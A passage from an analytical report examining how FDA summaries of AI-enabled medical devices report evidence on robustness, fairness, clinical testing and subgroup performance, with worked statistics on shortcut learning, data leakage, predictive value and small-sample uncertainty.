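The evidence reported varies by specialty. Robustness evidence appeared in 80.0% of the included summaries for eye devices, 59.4% for radiology devices and 50.0% for cardiology devices. Usability evidence was more common for eye devices (60.0%) and cardiology devices (52.2%) than overall. Pathology had the highest rates for traceability (60.0%) and explainability (20.0%), which Salih and colleagues attribute to the field's emphasis on auditing and on reviewing individual cases. But the percentages for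 pathology and eye devices are all multiples of 20, as they would be if each field had only five summaries. In that case, a single summary could change a percentage by 20 points, so these differences may be largely due to chance.

Salih and colleagues also compared radiology with all other specialties combined. The odds that a summary covered at least three principles were 0.73 times as high in radiology (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.15). They conclude that the gap affects the whole field, and they also found no clear effect of the year of clearance. But the interval for radiology is wide enough to include less than half the odds of other specialties as well as slightly better odds, so the audit doesn't show that the specialties are equally good at reporting.

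### The 586 excluded summaries

According to the audit's abstract, 24.7% of summaries contain no evidence for any principle. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had already removed 586 summaries for lack of evidence, so it probably understates how common such summaries are.

If the excluded summaries count as zero, as the stated reason for excluding them implies, then 714 of the 1,105 summaries (65%) document nothing. Reporting of robustness falls from 57.6% to 27%, and of explainability from 3.5% to 1.6%. The ranking of the principles stays the same, but the headline figure in the abstract makes reporting look much better than it was, which weakens the researchers' own argument.

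For a hospital that looks up a device on FDA's list, the relevant figures are those for all 1,105 summaries. It has roughly a one in three chance of finding evidence on at least one of the principles, and about a one in eight chance of finding evidence of fairness. The figures for the 519 cover only the summaries that passed the screening. Presumably most of the 128 included summaries with no evidence contained a keyword but reported nothing to support it, though Salih and colleagues do not explain how these differ from the 586 that were screened out.

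The 65% figure depends on how accurate the screening was. If a tenth of the 586 excluded summaries contained evidence that the researchers missed, the share with none would fall to 59%. For most summaries to contain any evidence, the researchers would have to have missed it in 162 of the excluded ones, more than a quarter. That would be a large error, but it is hard to rule out with this method.

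### How well the audit measures reporting

The keywords are the weakest part of the method. A company might write that its program found 91% of blockages in women and 86% in men. This is the kind of evidence needed to assess fairness, but the sentence contains none of the 19 keywords. The list also uses the British spelling "generalisability", so a literal search would miss "generalizability" in an American document.

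To guard against such misses, the researchers also reviewed summaries that contained no keyword, but they do not report how many they reviewed or what they found. They seem not to have done the same check on summaries that did contain a keyword. If a summary mentioned "usability" on one page and gave results by sex on another, the reviewers may have read only the page on usability. The figures for fairness and universality could therefore be too low, because companies can easily report both in everyday statistical language.

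Other features of the audit make the figures too high. The list of accepted matches includes traceability matrices, which are tables that link each software requirement to its test. These matrices show that engineers tested what they had planned to build, but not where the training scans came from or who will check the program next year. The list also includes confidence scores under explainability, although a score of 90% indicates only the program's level of confidence, not the reason for its result. Under bias and fairness, the list includes randomising the order of cases, which is a sensible precaution in a reader study but doesn't show how the program performs in different groups of patients.

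It is unclear how strictly Salih and colleagues judged evidence of usability. They say they distinguished evidence about AI from routine references to a general usability standard for medical devices, but they also say that much of the usability evidence they found concerned compliance with such standards.

The criteria also overlap, so a summary with evidence on three principles may describe only one good study. A company that tests its program on scanners from three manufacturers could earn a yes for universality, which covers validation on several devices, and another for robustness, which covers varied image acquisition. The FUTURE-AI group's early drafts had a similar problem. They listed training on representative data under both fairness and robustness, and the group removed the duplicates it found.

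The yes-or-no scores record only whether a company disclosed something, so they don't measure how detailed the disclosure is or how well the device performs. A company that reports accuracy for men and women gets the same yes as one that also reports it by age, ethnicity and type of scanner. It gets a yes even if it reports a large gap between men and women. The audit also doesn't report how often two reviewers working separately reached the same verdict, so their consistency is unknown.

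Salih and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may miss differences in depth and quality, but they reply that this does not change their central finding that public documents often contain too little for an outsider to judge whether a device is trustworthy. The reply is convincing about quality, since a finer scale would have downgraded some of the yeses without adding any evidence. It is less convincing about the keywords, because a better search could have found more evidence.

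They also stress that they assessed what companies report, not the devices themselves. A company may have done a test and described it only in its confidential submission. They believe public trust can be damaged both when companies don't do the work and when they don't report it. They conclude that regulatory approval alone should not be used as a proxy for trustworthiness, and they call for a standard section on trustworthiness in future summaries.

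Even a perfect score would not show that a device is trustworthy. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, a report from an expert workshop, argues that following principles cannot by itself guarantee ethical AI, and that technical criteria alone cannot define trustworthy AI. Several FUTURE-AI practices, such as local checks and regular audits, depend on what hospitals and companies do after the sale, so a summary written before clearance can describe plans for them but cannot report their results.

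### Does a device have to explain its output?

Explainability has the lowest figure in the audit and is the principle whose importance researchers dispute most. Lekadir and colleagues argue that explanations help clinicians understand what a tool can and cannot do, and decide when to overrule it. If a stroke alert marks the suspicious artery, a specialist can look there first and may quickly see that the program was wrong. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists other reasons supporters give, including bias detection, informed consent and legal liability. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, some experts would ban "black box" systems from high-stakes decisions.

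Even the designers of a deep neural network cannot follow how it reaches an output, so developers often add a separate method that tries to reconstruct this afterwards. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describe how such methods can fail for individual patients. They caution against requiring explainability and recommend rigorous testing instead, on the developers' own data and data from elsewhere. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related objection from Babic and colleagues, who say these explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better.

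A poor explanation could do more harm than no explanation. A coloured patch over an artery looks convincing even when the program is wrong, and a tired doctor may accept the result. Lekadir and colleagues warn that explanations can raise confidence in a result unreasonably. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

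Starke and colleagues cite evidence that doctors do not necessarily mind a lack of explanation if a diagnostic system has been properly validated and they have other detailed information about it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, likewise says trust should rest on performance, including results for relevant subgroups. This is a good argument against requiring every device to provide explanations, but it makes the other gaps in the summaries more serious, because a company that relies on testing instead of explanation has to let people see the tests. The audit found evidence of universality, the principle closest to external testing, in only 174 of the 1,105 summaries.

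The audit is also stricter about explainability than the guideline it is based on. Lekadir and colleagues want developers to decide with users whether a tool needs explanations. For example, they consider explanations unnecessary for image segmentation, in which software outlines organs or tumours, but critical for diagnosis. Testing the explanations is one of four practices, out of 30, that they recommend rather than highly recommend for tools meant for clinical use. A program that outlines the heart could therefore follow the guideline without explaining anything and still be marked "no" in the audit. It would have been fairer to count only devices whose users need an explanation.

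Excluding explainability would barely change the main result. At most 18 more summaries would have no evidence, raising the share from 65% to 66%, and at most three summaries would cover all five remaining principles. If traceability were excluded too, on the grounds that much of it happens after the sale, at most 38 of the 1,105 summaries (3.4%) would cover the other four.

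## What do summaries say about the data and the tests behind a device?

A company that asks hospitals to rely on its testing has to tell them what it tested and on whom. That includes data provenance, meaning where, when and from whom it collected the training and test data, with what equipment, and how it labelled them. Radiologists ask about this too. Half of the 18 participants interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* wanted to know which patients the training data came from. Without such information, a reader of the summary can miss serious faults. The model may have learned to recognise something other than the disease, or the company may have tested it on patients whose data was also used to train it.

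### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A neural network uses any pattern that helps it get the training examples right, even one unrelated to disease. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a shortcut in chest X-rays. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested it on new images from both and from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

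They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect network scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The higher figure depended heavily on the mix of hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. The researchers therefore got an AUC of 0.861 by ignoring the images and simply ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. A network can easily learn this rule. One that they trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to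 mark left and right, but most other regions also identified the hospital.

The pneumonia model's AUC was 0.931 when patients from both hospitals were pooled, but 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. The model therefore did about as well in Indiana as at these two hospitals, and a buyer who saw only the pooled result would have expected far too much of it anywhere.

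To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built new training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model used a shortcut.

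Using data from a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Subtler differences between machines can have the same effect. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that a model for detecting COVID-19 can exploit the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, both of which depend on the equipment and its settings.

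A test at an outside hospital usually helps to expose shortcuts, but it can fail if the same shortcut works there. This is a central warning of *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of models whose training data combined COVID-19 images from one source with healthy images from another. It is therefore useful for a company to report that it used "external data", but the reader also needs to know whether the images of sick and healthy patients came from the same places and machines.

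### Testing on patients the model has already seen

Developers normally set aside some of their data for testing. If images of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising the patient.

*Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) measured the effect of overlap between training and test data in optical coherence tomography, a type of scan that produces a stack of very thin slices of tissue. Neighbouring slices look almost the same. On one set of 3,231 eye images from 45 people, the same type of model classified 90% of the test images correctly when the researchers assigned slices to training and testing at random, but 60% when they kept all the slices from each person together. Across the datasets studied, overlap inflated accuracy by between 5 and 30 percentage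 points.

Some of the overlap was already in the data researchers were given. In an earlier version of a widely used public collection of eye scans, 92% of the test set overlapped with the training set, so researchers who used the sets as supplied got inflated results without making any mistake. The problem persists in newer work. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, covers 16 publications, and the researchers confirmed in only four of them that they had divided their data by patient.

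These examples are research models. Overlap is probably rarer among cleared devices, because FDA reviewers look for separate training and test patients. But a hospital can confirm the separation only if the company describes it in the summary.

### How many summaries report a clinical study

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the 903 AI-enabled devices that FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. The researchers looked in each device's summary for a clinical performance study, meaning a test of the device's output on patients or patient data. They found one for 505 devices (55.9%). The summaries for another 218 (24.1%) stated that the company had not done one, and those for the remaining 180 (19.9%) did not state whether it had.

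An explicit "no" is not always a bad sign. The researchers point out that some software, such as a program that draws up work lists and links scans in a hospital's image archive, may not need a clinical study to show substantial equivalence. A summary that states there was no study is more useful than the 180 that leave the question open, because a reader can then judge whether a study was necessary.

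Of the 505 clinical studies reported, 259 (51.3%) had no stated design. Another 193 (38.2%) were retrospective, 41 (8.1%) were prospective without randomisation and 12 (2.4%) were randomised. Only 246 of the 903 summaries (27%) therefore reported both that a clinical study existed and what kind it was.

A study's design affects how far a buyer can rely on its result. A company that runs a retrospective study can leave out blurred or incomplete scans. The dental review found that nearly all the studies it covered had excluded poor-quality images, which made their test cases easier than those in routine practice. In a prospective study, researchers decide which patients to include before collecting data from them as they arrive, so difficult cases are harder to leave out. A randomised study assigns patients or doctors at random to groups with or without the device, so it can show whether the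 device changes care.

Accuracy figures were also missing from most of the 505 studies. Windecker and colleagues found sensitivity reported for 183 devices (36.2%), specificity for 176 (34.9%) and AUC for 82 (16.2%), often without a clear description of the patients tested. Most of the reported values were above 0.80, which is encouraging, but companies choose what to put in a summary, so the devices with published figures may perform better than the rest.

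Some of the missing figures do not apply to the device. A program that sharpens MRI images does not detect disease, so it has no sensitivity. Companies that make software for outlining organs usually report how closely its outlines match an expert's. The researchers did not separate such devices from diagnostic ones, so their percentages probably understate how often companies report accuracy where it applies.

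They also did not record the reference standard, the method a study uses to decide which patients have the disease. This standard can matter as much as the sample. In the pneumonia study, software labeled the Mount Sinai cases by reading radiologists' reports, and it counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. A model that matches such labels 90% of the time may match a firm diagnosis much less often.

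### Study size, sites and access to the data

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, audited an earlier group of 691 devices, which FDA had authorised by July 2023. They recorded more details of each study:

| Item | Summaries that report it | Share of the 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
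| Retrospective or prospective data | 305 | 44.1% |
| Number of sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 152 | 22.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 43 | 6.2% |
| Negative predictive value | 36 | 5.2% |
| AUC | 43 | 6.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 33 | 4.8% |

The number of test sites is the item most relevant to shortcuts, but companies gave it in fewer than one in five summaries. Where they did, the median was four, and the middle half of the studies had between two and seven. Testing at four hospitals is much better than testing at one, though a buyer would also want to know whether any of them had supplied training data.

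The median sample size was 300, with a range from 5 to 374,160. The article's opening summary calls this the size of the training sample and counts 385 devices with no reported figure, but the main text and table refer only to sample size and give 368, which matches the stated percentage. Three hundred scans would be very few for training a neural network but are an ordinary number for a test, and ContaCT's test set also had 300. Most of the figures are therefore probably test set sizes, in which case the audit provides little information about how much data companies used to build their models.

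Even for a test, the total number of patients is not enough to judge precision. If 60 of 300 patients have the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, because sensitivity is calculated from those 60 patients alone. If only three have the disease, the study can hardly measure sensitivity.

Among the 368 devices with a stated study design, Lin and colleagues classified 149 studies as comparative, 95 as cross-sectional, 63 as case-control, 55 as cohort studies and six as randomised trials. Five summaries reported effects on efficiency, such as time to treatment, and three reported patient outcomes. Nearly all the published evidence concerns what the software detects or measures rather than what happens to patients afterwards.

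Safety assessment results appeared in 195 summaries (28.2%), and only 42 (6.1%) listed possible risks to health, such as a wrong result from the algorithm or a user error. The researchers' counts imply that 11 of 20 De Novo summaries (55%) included a safety assessment, compared with 182 of 668 summaries (27%) for 510(k) devices. This is roughly what one would expect, since FDA staff, not the companies, write the De Novo summaries. Twenty summaries are too few to tell how large the difference is.

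Readers can look for evidence outside the summaries. Data from testing or validation were available online for 79 devices (11.4%). The team also searched two databases of medical research and found peer-reviewed publications related to 272 devices (39.4%), most of which had only one or two. The situation seems similar for buyers in Europe, where a study cited by Petrick and colleagues found peer-reviewed performance data for 36 of 100 AI products on sale. Petrick and colleagues, who are FDA staff, also acknowledge that the agency's summaries may lack information some readers need.

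Neither audit shows how often companies disclose the source of their training data. The closest figure comes from Salih and colleagues, who found evidence of traceability, a category that includes data provenance, in 43 of 1,105 summaries. Many companies say little even about the model. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* and found no specific information about AI for 158 (15.6%) and only basic terms for another 291 (28.6%).

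### Why the two audits give different numbers

Windecker and colleagues found sensitivity reported for 36.2% of the 505 devices with a clinical study, while Lin and colleagues found it reported for 24.0% of all 691 devices. The figures differ mainly because of these denominators, so the next table uses all devices as the denominator for both.

| Reported in the summary | 903 devices, to August 2024 | 691 devices, to July 2023 |
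|---|---|---|
| Retrospective or prospective data | 246 (27.2%) | 305 (44.1%) |
| Any prospective data | 53 (5.9%) | 53 (7.7%) |
| Randomised trial | 12 (1.3%) | 6 (0.9%) |
| Sensitivity | 183 (20.3%) | 166 (24.0%) |
| Specificity | 176 (19.5%) | 152 (22.0%) |
| AUC | 82 (9.1%) | 43 (6.2%) |

On this basis the audits are much closer, and the order for sensitivity is reversed. Roughly one summary in five gives it.

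The first row still shows a large gap that dates cannot explain. The larger audit covers the smaller one's whole period plus another 13 months, so it should have found at least as many summaries that report whether the data were retrospective or prospective, but it found 59 fewer. The likely reason is a difference in coding rules. Lin and colleagues counted any retrospective or prospective data cited in the summary, whereas Windecker and colleagues recorded the design only of clinical performance studies. If a company tested its software on stored scans and did not present this as a clinical study, the summary could count in Lin's audit but not in Windecker's.

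Coders can also disagree when they follow the same rules. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract information from 1,227 summaries and compared its answers with human readers' answers. Two regulatory experts independently read the same 11 summaries from this set and agreed on about 86% of the items about clinical testing and differences from the predicate, so differences of a few percentage points between audits mean little.

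Studies agree more closely on how often summaries report testing. Li and colleagues found clinical testing in 54% of summaries, close to the 55.9% in the audit of 903 devices, even though their model matched the human readers on this item only 81% of the time. They found prospective testing in about 10%, and Loganathan and colleagues found it in less than 20%. Results for the number of test sites vary more, again because the studies define the item differently. Li and colleagues counted any mention of two or more sites, which appears in over half of the most recent summaries, while Lin and colleagues counted only summaries that gave the number.

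### What a hospital cannot calculate

As the example of ContaCT showed, a program with the same accuracy gives a much larger share of correct alerts where the disease is common. Researchers call that share the positive predictive value. A hospital can calculate it only if it knows the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of all tested patients who have the disease:

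positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a clinic uses a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to screen 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease. The program flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 8.3% of its alerts are right. In a specialist department where 20% of 10,000 patients have the disease, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 sick patients and 800 of the 8,000 healthy ones, so 69.2% of its alerts are right.

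A company that tested the program in the specialist department could truthfully report a predictive value of 69%. If the company left out the prevalence, the screening clinic could not tell that its own figure would be about 8%. The problem is worse in case-control studies, because the researchers choose how many sick and healthy patients to include. A study with equal numbers of each would give the same program a predictive value of 90%, which would reflect that choice more than the mix of patients a clinic would see.

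The decision threshold also matters. Most diagnostic models produce a score, and the device raises an alert when the score is above a threshold chosen by the company. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show which one the company chose. All three rows of the table below describe the same model with an AUC of 0.965, assuming the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width.

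| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that are right at 1% prevalence | Alerts that are right at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 59% | 2.4% | 37.6% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 8.3% | 69.2% |
| High | 59% | 99% | 37.3% | 93.7% |

A screening clinic that knew only the AUC couldn't tell whether as few as 1 in 42 of the device's alerts would be correct or more than 1 in 3. It also couldn't tell whether the device would miss 1 in 100 sick patients or 41 in 100. Windecker and colleagues found that some real devices had a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity.

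The pneumonia model shows how large the effect can be. Zech and colleagues set its threshold separately for each test to catch about 95% of cases. At Mount Sinai, 49% of the X-rays it flagged showed pneumonia, compared with 1.5% at NIH and 1.3% in Indiana. Its specificity was also lower at NIH and in Indiana, but most of the difference came from their lower prevalence. Even with Mount Sinai's specificity, only about 2% of the X-rays flagged at NIH would have shown pneumonia.

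To predict how many of a device's alerts will be correct, a hospital needs to know the prevalence of the condition, which it can often estimate from its own records. It also needs the device's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the device uses, and some assurance that they will hold for its own patients. At most 152 of the 691 summaries in Lin and colleagues' audit (22%) contained both sensitivity and specificity. Almarie and colleagues found both for 49 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (29.2%).

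## What do summaries say about performance in different groups of patients?

When a summary reports a device's sensitivity and specificity, it usually gives one figure for each, covering all the test patients together. A hospital can't tell from these figures whether the device works less well in older people or in people with darker skin.

Suppose a company states that 40 of its 300 test patients were Black. A hospital would then know how many Black patients were tested, but not how well the device worked for them. To show that, the company would have to report sensitivity and specificity separately for Black patients. If those figures were worse, someone would still have to act on them. The company could retrain the model, or FDA could restrict the device's use, require a warning or order another study.

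Audits often combine patient counts and accuracy by group under one label, such as "demographic reporting", and rarely check whether anyone acted on a difference between groups. But a company can enroll diverse patients without showing whether its device is equally accurate for each group. The developers of EarliPoint, a tool for assessing young children for autism, repeated their study in a more diverse set of children but did not report the AUC for each group, according to the review *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*.

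### Who was in the test

The most widely cited figures on this subject come from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), a review of the public documents for 692 devices that FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. A reviewer with a background in computer science, medicine or clinical research read each document and recorded items based on a reporting checklist for clinical trials of AI. The team settled unclear cases by consensus.

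Race or ethnicity appeared in 25 documents (3.6%), age in 134 (19.4%), and socioeconomic data such as income in six (0.9%). The article's abstract says that 81.6% of the documents gave no age, but the count of 134 implies 80.6%. The discussion contains a larger error, giving 14.5% for race or ethnicity when the count of 25 supports 3.6%.

Even the 3.6% figure may be too high, because the reviewers accepted information about the "tested or intended users", so a company could qualify by describing its intended users without describing the patients it tested. The audit also did not record whether companies reported accuracy for each group, so it provides no direct evidence of how evenly the devices perform.

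These figures are out of date. Almarie and colleagues found that 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (15.5%) had a summary that reported race or ethnicity. Different teams read the two sets of documents, so part of the increase may come from their rules, but a fourfold increase is unlikely to come from that alone. Sex appeared in 73 of the 2024 summaries (43.5%), and only 22 reported both sex and race.

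The table below compares these results with those of two other audits. Each percentage is a share of all devices in that audit, including those without a clinical study.

| Audit | Devices | Information in the summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, to 2023 | Any demographic data | 22.1% |
| | | Age | 19.4% |
| | | Race or ethnicity | 3.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | Demographic characteristics | 4.5% |
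| | | Assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | Sex subgroups | 16.1% |
| | | Age subgroups | 13.0% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | Sex | 43.5% |
| | | Race or ethnicity | 15.5% |

The first two audits covered almost the same devices, yet one found demographic data five times as often as the other, so they must have used different definitions. Lin and colleagues also found assessments of bias more often than demographic characteristics, which is odd because a company can hardly report a comparison of men and women without showing that it tested both. Their data on these assessments are probably the closest any of these audits comes to measuring accuracy by group. Most of the assessments covered sex and age, but few covered race, body mass index or skin tone.

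Among the 505 devices with a clinical study, Windecker and colleagues found "information on sex subgroups" for 145 (28.7%) and on age subgroups for 117 (23.2%). This could mean that the company reported accuracy separately for men and women, or only that it described the men and women in the study. Salih and colleagues looked specifically for evidence of fairness and found it in about one summary in eight.

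### Who got accurate results

The distinction is much clearer in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), a review of 545 published studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on patients from outside the development data. For each study, the review records separately whether the researchers counted the patients in at least two groups and whether they gave the product's performance in each.

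| Patients divided by | Studies that count patients in each group | Studies that also give performance in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 77 |

About 72% of the studies counted patients by group, but only 14% also reported performance by group. An audit that checked only for counts would have made the studies look much more informative than they are.

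In the review, studies that a manufacturer paid for were about as likely to report performance by group as other studies (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.92). This offers no support for the suspicion that companies are hiding bad results, although the interval is wide enough that there could be a real difference in either direction. Independent researchers also leave these results out, perhaps often because they designed the study to answer a different question.

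The review covers journal articles, which companies do not have to publish. A hospital may therefore find subgroup results in an article but not in the product's summary, or the reverse. For the chest X-ray program Lunit Insight CXR, the most studied product, 16 of 34 studies reported performance for at least one set of patient groups. Most of the other products had only one study.

### How an average hides a failing group

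As the example of stroke patients over 80 showed, a good overall figure can hide a much lower one for a particular group. How much lower it can be depends on the size of the group. Suppose a stroke program detects the blocked artery in 900 of 1,000 stroke patients, a sensitivity of 90%, and 150 of the 1,000 belong to a minority group.

Walston and colleagues give a formula for the worst case, in which every patient the program misses belongs to the same group:

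lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of patients

In the example, the program misses 100 patients. If all 100 were in the minority group of 150, sensitivity in that group would be 50 out of 150, or 33%. When the formula gives a negative number, the minimum sensitivity is zero, meaning the program could miss everyone in the group.

| Group's share of the patients with the disease | Lowest possible sensitivity if the overall figure is 90% | Lowest possible sensitivity if the overall figure is 95% |
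|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 30% | 67% | 83% |
| 15% | 33% | 67% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers applied the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, whose average sensitivity across the studies was 84%. Women made up 47% of the patients, so the program's sensitivity in women could in principle be as low as 66%. For Asian patients, who made up about 14% of a typical dataset, it could be as low as zero.

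These examples use each group's share of all patients, but the formula strictly needs its share of the patients who have the disease, since sensitivity depends only on them. If women are half of the patients in a study but a quarter of those with the disease, the average sensitivity reflects performance in women much less than their share of the study suggests.

The formula shows what an overall figure cannot rule out, not what is likely. Nobody has shown that Lunit's program misses a third of the women with disease. But a good overall figure gives almost no assurance to a hospital that treats many patients from a small group.

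### Why small tests cannot settle the question

Reporting accuracy by group would solve this problem if the groups were large enough, but in a typical test they are too small. The median study size in Lin and colleagues' audit was 300 patients. If 15% of the patients in a study that size come from a minority group, that is 45 people. If 20% of those have the disease, the program's sensitivity in the group is calculated from nine patients.

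If the program catches eight of the nine cases, or 89%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to nearly 100%. That result is consistent with a program that misses about half of the group's cases or one that misses hardly any. Even if the program caught all nine, the lower limit would be 66%.

A company could easily draw the wrong conclusion from numbers like these. If the program's true sensitivity in the group is only 70%, it still has about a one in five chance of catching at least eight of the nine. If the true sensitivity is 90%, it has a slightly larger chance of catching seven or fewer, which would look like a problem. A company that checks many small groups will also find some gaps by chance.

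Walston and colleagues calculated how many patients a study needs to compare groups usefully, using tuberculosis as an example. A study needs 139 people with the disease in each group to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about five percentage points. At a prevalence of 10%, comparing men with women therefore requires about 2,800 patients. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were probably too small to compare even the two sexes, which are usually the largest groups in a study.

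To include 139 patients with the disease from the minority group in the example above, a company that took patients as they came would need a study of more than 4,600 people. It would need far fewer if it deliberately looked for scans from that group. The number of sick patients in the group matters, not their share of the study, so a company that tests software on stored scans can often fix the problem by including more scans from sick patients in that group.

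A summary should give the number of sick patients in each group. Without those numbers, a statement like "Sensitivity was similar in all racial groups" is almost useless. If a company reports that its device detected the disease in "8 of 9" sick patients in a group, readers can see both the result and that the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Do real systems work worse for some patients?

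Some medical AI performs worse for certain groups of patients, but there is little direct evidence on whether cleared devices do. Walston and colleagues write that hardly any evidence exists to prove or disprove bias against subgroups in commercial products. Most of what researchers know about such bias comes from medical AI models in general.

Almarie and colleagues cite a review of AI for heart disease in which nine of 11 studies found significant differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups. The largest gap they mention was 13 percentage points in sensitivity between Black and White patients (52.6% against 39.6%). A broader review of 27 studies, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, reports that several found lower sensitivity or more missed diagnoses in minority groups, though results varied with the model, the type of image and the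 patients. However, the review also lists a study of how often Black and Hispanic men get a prostate MRI, which does not measure the accuracy of AI.

Other tests find no large gap by race. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* describes a test of EchoNext-Mini, a model that checks electrocardiograms for signs of heart disease. On more than 45,000 records from outside its development data, the model's AUC was 0.802 for Black patients and 0.786 for White patients. It was 0.778 for men and 0.801 for women.

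Age made more difference. The AUC was 0.773 in patients under 65 and 0.732 in those aged 80 and over. All three age groups had a lower AUC than either men or women, probably because heart disease was more than twice as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so the model could do well on a mixed group partly by giving older patients higher scores. That would not help a cardiologist whose patients are all over 80. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model gained in a similar way from mixing patients from two hospitals.

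Performance can also vary with patients' medical history. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* describes a Mayo Clinic tool for predicting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The tool was highly accurate in the clinic's general population but only slightly better than chance in some higher-risk patients, such as those who had just had a certain type of heart surgery. A heart surgeon could not have learned this from a summary that broke down performance only by race and sex.

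Some of the best evidence on how an authorised device performs in different groups of patients is in FDA's decision summary for DermaSensor, a handheld skin-cancer detector. In its main study, the device correctly identified 72 of 299 harmless lesions as harmless in patients aged 50 to 59 (24%), but only 34 of 281 in patients aged 70 to 89 (12%). The rate was low at all ages, but the difference between these two groups is too large to put down to chance.

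### DermaSensor: thin data on darker skin

DermaSensor is meant for doctors who are not dermatologists. The doctor touches a suspicious spot with the tip of the device, which shines light into the skin and analyses the light that returns. It then displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further" to help the doctor decide whether to refer the patient. FDA granted the De Novo request in January 2024. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* reproduces the decision summary, which is unusually detailed about the study participants.

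The main study enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 lesions at 22 sites in the United States and Australia. The device detected 95.5% of the skin cancers, compared with 83.0% for the primary care doctors in the study, but its specificity was 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the doctors.

Of the 1,005 patients, 976 (97.1%) were White and seven were Black. The patients varied slightly more by skin type. Dermatologists classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (always burns) to type VI (never burns). Types IV to VI accounted for 276 patients, but only 18 of them had type VI. Darker skin types were even less well represented in the training data, where 11 of 1,067 people had type V or VI and about a third had no recorded skin type.

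Melanoma is the most dangerous of the three cancers the device looks for. The patients with skin types IV to VI had 12 melanomas, counting severely atypical moles. The device caught ten and the doctors caught eight. FDA cautiously called this "suggestive of a margin of safety" between the device and the doctors, but that conclusion depends heavily on two lesions. The 95% confidence interval for the device's sensitivity, based on ten out of 12, runs from about 52% to 98%.

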